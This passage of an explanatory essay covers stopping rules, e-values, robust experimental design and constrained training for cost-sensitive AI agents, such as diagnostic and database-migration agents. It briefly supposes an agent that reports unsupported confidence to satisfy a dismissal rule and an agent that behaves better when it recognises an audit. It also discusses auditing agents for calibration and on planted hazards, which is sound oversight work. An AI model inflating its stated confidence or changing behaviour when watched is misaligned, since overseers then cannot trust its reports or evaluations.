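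The stopping points are seven steps apart, and the actual error rates are

false alarms = (4⁵ − 1) / (4⁷ − 1) = 6.2%

misses = (4² − 1) / (4⁷ − 1) = 0.09%.

The agent runs an average of 3.3 tests on sick patients and 7.6 on healthy ones. If it stopped at a lead of two in either direction, it would average 2.9 tests for both groups and miss 5.9% of the sick. Nearly all the extra money is spent on healthy patients, so an agent with a cost penalty could save the most by testing them less.

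The developer can also use the calculation to see what the limit costs. If 2% of patients have the disease and a test costs $500, requiring five net negatives instead of four costs about $14 million for each miss it prevents. A developer who values the harm of a miss at $1 million has set the limit too low or needs a better test.

### Faults that several tests share

Wald's theorem assumes that test results are independent. Suppose that 1% of blood samples are spoiled, that every test on a spoiled sample comes back negative, and that the agent runs all of a patient's tests on one sample. The agent will dismiss every sick patient whose sample is spoiled. These patients alone make the miss rate 1%, ten times the limit, and misses on good samples bring it to 1.1%. Requiring ten or even fifty negatives would increase the cost of testing but would not bring the rate below 1%.

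An agent that knew about spoiled samples would conclude that four negatives in a row favour health by about 36 to 1, not 256 to 1. A fifth negative would lower the figure to 32 to 1, because a longer run of negatives is more likely to mean a spoiled sample. No run of negatives from one sample can reach 900 to 1. A second sample helps much more, since the chance that both are spoiled is only 0.01% if they spoil independently. But an agent that believes its tests are independent has no reason to take a second sample.

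Software agents face the same problem when they run five test suites in one misconfigured environment or ask one language model the same question five times.

### Wrong likelihoods and missing hypotheses

The developer may also be wrong about the test's accuracy. If the test is right 70% of the time and the agent keeps the rule designed for 80%, the miss rate rises to 1.2% and the false alarm rate to 18%. Leaving out a hypothesis does more harm. If some patients have a third disease, for which the test is equally likely to come back positive or negative, the agent dismisses 29% of them and treats the rest for the wrong disease.

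Statisticians call these errors model misspecification. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that misspecification affects adaptive testing twice, because the same model chooses the tests and interprets the results. They split the average squared error of a prediction into

B + C + 2A.

B is the gap between the truth and the best prediction the model allows, and C is the gap between that best prediction and the one the agent learned. A measures whether the two gaps point the same way. The choice of tests cannot change B, but a poor choice can increase C and A.

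When an agent fits a straight line, the most informative measurements under that model are at the two ends of the range. If the true relationship is a curve, an agent that measures only at the ends will never find out. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes occasional catastrophic failures in which an adaptive method gets stuck choosing similar queries. The method accounts for uncertainty within the model but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

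### A reserve for "none of these"

*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, describes enlarging the model as a natural remedy. For a diagnostic agent, the simplest way to do this is to reserve some probability for "none of these".

Suppose the agent starts with 49% on each of two diseases and 2% on "none of these", and assumes the 80% test is equally likely to point to either disease if the patient has neither. Twenty results then split eleven to nine. Without the 2% reserve, the agent would be 94% sure of the leading disease, because only the difference of two results would affect its estimate. With the reserve, it gives that disease 51% and "none of these" 45%, which is a reason to widen the search or refer the patient.

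The protection depends on the 2% and on the results an unknown disease is assumed to produce, and somebody has to choose both. If an unlisted disease reliably makes the test point to A, five such results in a row shrink the reserve to 0.4%, and the agent confidently diagnoses A. The reserve helps the agent detect an unlisted disease only when the results don't fit any listed one.

### Tests that harm or change the subject

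Wald's limits apply only to wrong decisions, not to harm from the tests themselves. Suppose each test carries a 0.1% risk of a complication as serious as a missed disease. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of them sick, the five-negative rule would cause seven or eight such complications. Dismissing everyone without testing would miss all 20 sick patients, so some testing is still worthwhile, but the strict limit on misses now causes much of the harm. The developer has to set a limit on total harm, including harm from the tests.

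A test can also change what later tests find. A trial dose of antibiotic may turn later cultures negative without curing the infection, and a coding agent's dry run may leave a table locked. Waiting also changes later results when a disease progresses. The theory can handle a changing patient or database if the developer describes how each test changes it, but that requires knowing far more than the test's accuracy.

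### Probabilities that the agent supplies

In these examples the agent works with probabilities that someone else has measured, but a language model often supplies its own. If the rule is to dismiss a patient at 99.9% confidence, an agent trained to save money can satisfy it by reporting 99.9% confidence even if the evidence doesn't support it.

The alternative is to calculate the evidence outside the agent, from logged results and measured accuracies. Such estimates don't have to be very good to be useful. In the file-reading task of Ding and colleagues, a small separate model predicted each file's format from its name and was right about 67% of the time. Agents did gradually worse as the researchers made the predictor less accurate, but even noisy predictions helped. The medical literature already reports the accuracies of common blood tests, but somebody would have to measure them for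 a web search or a question to a colleague.

### Error limits that hold whenever the agent stops

An agent under pressure to save money may check after every result whether it can stop. The error rates of ordinary significance tests don't hold in this case, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Anytime-valid inference methods have error limits that hold however often the agent checks the data and whenever it stops.

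Its basic tool is the e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

To decide on dismissals, the agent bets against the hypothesis that the patient is sick. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4 after each negative result, and divides it by 4 after each positive one. For a sick patient, the average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1, so the game is fair. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then gives

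P(the stake ever reaches 1/α, if the patient is sick) ≤ α.

With α at 0.1%, the agent may dismiss the patient once the stake reaches 1,000, which again takes five net negatives. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) notes that a likelihood-ratio bet like this one is Wald's test without the threshold for accepting the hypothesis. Even an agent that kept testing every sick patient indefinitely, hoping for five net negatives, would wrongly dismiss only 0.098% of them.

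The agent doesn't have to announce its stopping rule, and it can choose each test based on earlier results. It can also stop at a stake of 256 and hand the case to a doctor, who can continue from that stake. If the developer knows only that the test detects at least 70% of sick patients, the agent can multiply the stake by 0.8/0.3 after a negative and by 0.2/0.7 after a positive. The guarantee then holds for every detection rate of 70% or more, but dismissal takes eight negatives in a row instead of five.

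The guarantee covers only the hypothesis as the developer stated it, and on a spoiled sample the stake reaches 1,024 after five tests every time. The agent must also count every result, including any it would prefer to omit. Brannath and Fischer add that e-values may need more data than older adaptive designs for clinical trials, because e-values usually leave part of the permitted error rate unused, while those designs aim to use all of it. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that some valid procedures have no power at all. For example, an agent whose stake always stays at 1 would avoid wrongful dismissals only because it would never dismiss anyone.

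According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by the choice of stopping rule only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. Bayesians often regard their methods as unaffected by that choice.

### Monitoring the agent's stated probabilities

E-values can also test an agent's calibration while it is in use. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies them to economic forecasts, and the same method can test an agent's decisions to dismiss patients. Suppose an agent claims that at most 0.1% of the patients it dismisses are sick. An auditor follows up a random sample and bets that the true share is 1%, starting with a stake of 1 and multiplying it by 10 for each sick patient found and by 0.991 for each healthy one. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever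 reaching 20. Finding a second sick patient within the first 180 or so follow-ups would bring the stake to 20 or more.

According to the economic paper, the practical challenge is finding e-values powerful enough to detect miscalibration. The auditor has the same difficulty. If the true share were 0.3%, three times what the agent claimed, the stake would tend to shrink, and the auditor might never notice the discrepancy.

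### Discounting the evidence

Robust design takes it for granted that the model is somewhat wrong. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of tests as a game. The experimenter chooses how to test, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst way for the data to arise within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The best response includes a discounted form of Bayes' rule,

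new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood^α,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, each result of the 80% test shifts the odds by 2 instead of 4, so the agent needs four net positives to treat and ten net negatives to dismiss.

| The test in reality | Misses at full weight | Misses at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.09% | 0.0001% |
| Right 70% of the time | 1.2% | 0.02% |
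| Right 80% of the time, but 1% of samples are spoiled | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Discounting brings misses back under the limit when the test is less accurate than claimed, but it barely reduces misses caused by spoiled samples. It also raises the average number of tests on a healthy patient from 7.6 to 16.6 when the original model is correct.

In their simulations, Abdulsamad and colleagues gave the experimenter a slightly wrong model of each of two standard problems. The best discounted design reduced the typical error by a third when comparing two success rates, but by only 4% when fitting a line. They describe α as a subjective choice made before seeing the data, and acknowledge that worst-case designs can be too conservative.

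*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) offers a more selective method, which can give less weight to results that look like outliers. In a simulated drug study with five measurements, it did better than standard design when the data contained many outliers, but it learned more slowly and so did worse when they contained none. This selectivity is also risky for an agent that looks for rare harms, because an odd result may come from faulty equipment or may be the first sign of a disease that isn't on the list.

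### Limits that hold only on average

An error limit still needs a training method that enforces it. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises a reward while keeping the average amount of some harm below a limit. Many of its methods use a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it complies.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach using 2,428 records of visits to general practitioners. The agent can question, examine, test, diagnose, treat or refer the patient to a specialist, and the benchmark counts missed referrals and the cost of tests separately from accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty lets an agent accept safety violations whenever the reward for accuracy is large enough.

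Of 16 models tested without additional training, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate. It got 70.0% of diagnoses right but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of referrals, but it failed to manage 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have treated. Training a model with an adjustable penalty improved on ordinary reinforcement learning, but safety failures remained far above a clinically acceptable level.

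An agent can meet an average limit and still do badly on the cases that matter. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls one version of this "safety compensation". If a harm score below zero counts as safe, three safe answers at −1 cancel out one dangerous answer at +3. Similarly, an agent with a 0.1% overall limit on misses could ignore a disease that makes up 0.1% of dangerous cases. A guarantee that holds with high probability may not solve this. The one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to the expected harm, not the harm in every run.

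Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained simulated robots to reach targets while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 violations per run on average. They used five standard algorithms on up to three tasks. In the worst 10% of runs, violations averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

Most of these robots also broke the average limit, so they are poor evidence that a robot can meet that limit and still have dangerous runs. The clear example is an algorithm called CPO, which averaged 19 violations on one task, within the limit, but 139 in its worst runs. It also scored only 2.9 on the task, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

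Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on that task, including some aimed directly at the worst runs. The robots' task scores collapsed towards zero before the worst runs came within the limit. In simulated walking and running, by contrast, several methods controlled the worst runs without this collapse. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible only when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. Before training a diagnostic agent to meet the limit, a developer should therefore check whether any affordable set of tests can meet it.

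### Minimising cost at a required reliability

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Wald's objective with language models. A cheap model and an expensive one work on a question for up to four rounds. After each round, a policy either accepts one of their answers or continues. The policy is trained to minimise fees while the system's set of possible answers contains the right one at a required rate, such as 90%. On two question-answering benchmarks, the method met its targets and cost up to 30% less than other cost-saving methods.

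The guarantee has an exception for questions that neither model gets right in any round, which is another case of the missing-hypothesis problem. If 15% of the questions were like this, a system could meet a 90% target even if only 75% of its sets contained the right answer. The target also treats all mistakes alike, so each serious harm would need a separate limit.

### Checks that the agent cannot skip

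A developer can take some decisions away from the agent. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, the software offers only the actions allowed at each stage, so an agent can't prescribe treatment before making a diagnosis. A migration tool could likewise require the raw output of a backup check before starting.

Required checks cost money in every case, even when they do more harm than good, so the list should contain only checks that pass the testing threshold. Required checks also cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw. Chen and colleagues imposed their order of actions on every model and describe it as a control for the benchmark, so their results don't show how much safety it added.

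### Stopping a model evaluation early

Sequential design theory fits the testing of AI models better than it fits diagnosis. Evaluators can shuffle the questions, asking one question needn't affect the answer to the next, and the person who sets the stopping rule usually wants an accurate result.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once the score is precise enough. By default, it stops when a 97% credible interval is less than five percentage points wide. This interval is the range that contains the true score with 97% probability, according to the statistical model. Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end, most with 2,000 trials, and recorded where the program would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the final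 scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

In simulations of right-or-wrong questions that varied in difficulty, the intervals contained the true score about 80% of the time, though they were meant to do so 94% of the time.

Rare successes are even harder to handle, and they matter most in evaluations for dangerous abilities. In a simulation with a success rate of 0.65%, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. This overestimate erred on the side of caution, but a model with this success rate would have no successes in 120 trials 46% of the time. A safeguard that requires more precision at low scores delayed stopping until trial 910 and brought the estimate to 0.8%.

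The safeguard never switched on in the nine main evaluations, where the lowest score was about 5%. In the simulation, Pilditch set it to switch on below 10%, but the program's default is 1%. Since the premature estimate was 2.7%, the default setting might not have prevented the error.

### An objective in order

A safer objective puts cost last. For an agent that runs database migrations, it could look like this:

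1. Name the harms and limit each one. The agent may lose at most one database in 20,000 runs. If it can't meet that limit, it must hand the job to an engineer, at a price that discourages it from handing over every job.
2. Fix the required checks. The migration tool won't start without the raw output of the backup check.
3. Measure the full cost, including the engineer's time and the customer's downtime, in a record that the agent can't edit.
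4. Minimise that cost among the policies that satisfy the first two steps.
5. Audit the agent on cases that contain the rare hazards.

In the earlier example, a failed migration and a bad backup coincide once in 1,000 runs. If auditors stage 300 runs with both, they see as many dangerous cases as they would in 300,000 ordinary runs. An agent whose check catches 98% of bad backups should lose about six of the 300 databases, equivalent to one loss in 50,000 ordinary runs. Auditors should mix the staged runs with ordinary ones, since an agent that recognises an audit may behave better.

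Very strict limits on miss rates are hard to verify, even with staged cases. To be 95% confident that an agent misses fewer than 0.1% of sick patients, auditors would need to test it on about 3,000 sick patients and see no misses. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.09% would usually fail, because it would miss two or three of them on average. Passing reliably requires a miss rate well below the limit or a much larger audit.

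Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. Si and colleagues minimised cost under a general reliability target, but without limits on particular harms. Chen and colleagues trained against one particular harm, missed referrals, but did not reduce it enough. In SDBench, the agent cannot control the cost tally, but the tally omits several real costs. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on the whole sequence, or to have audited a cost-trained agent on planted hazards. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with an ordinary cost penalty and one with the ordered objective, and compare how many planted hazards each misses at the same average cost.
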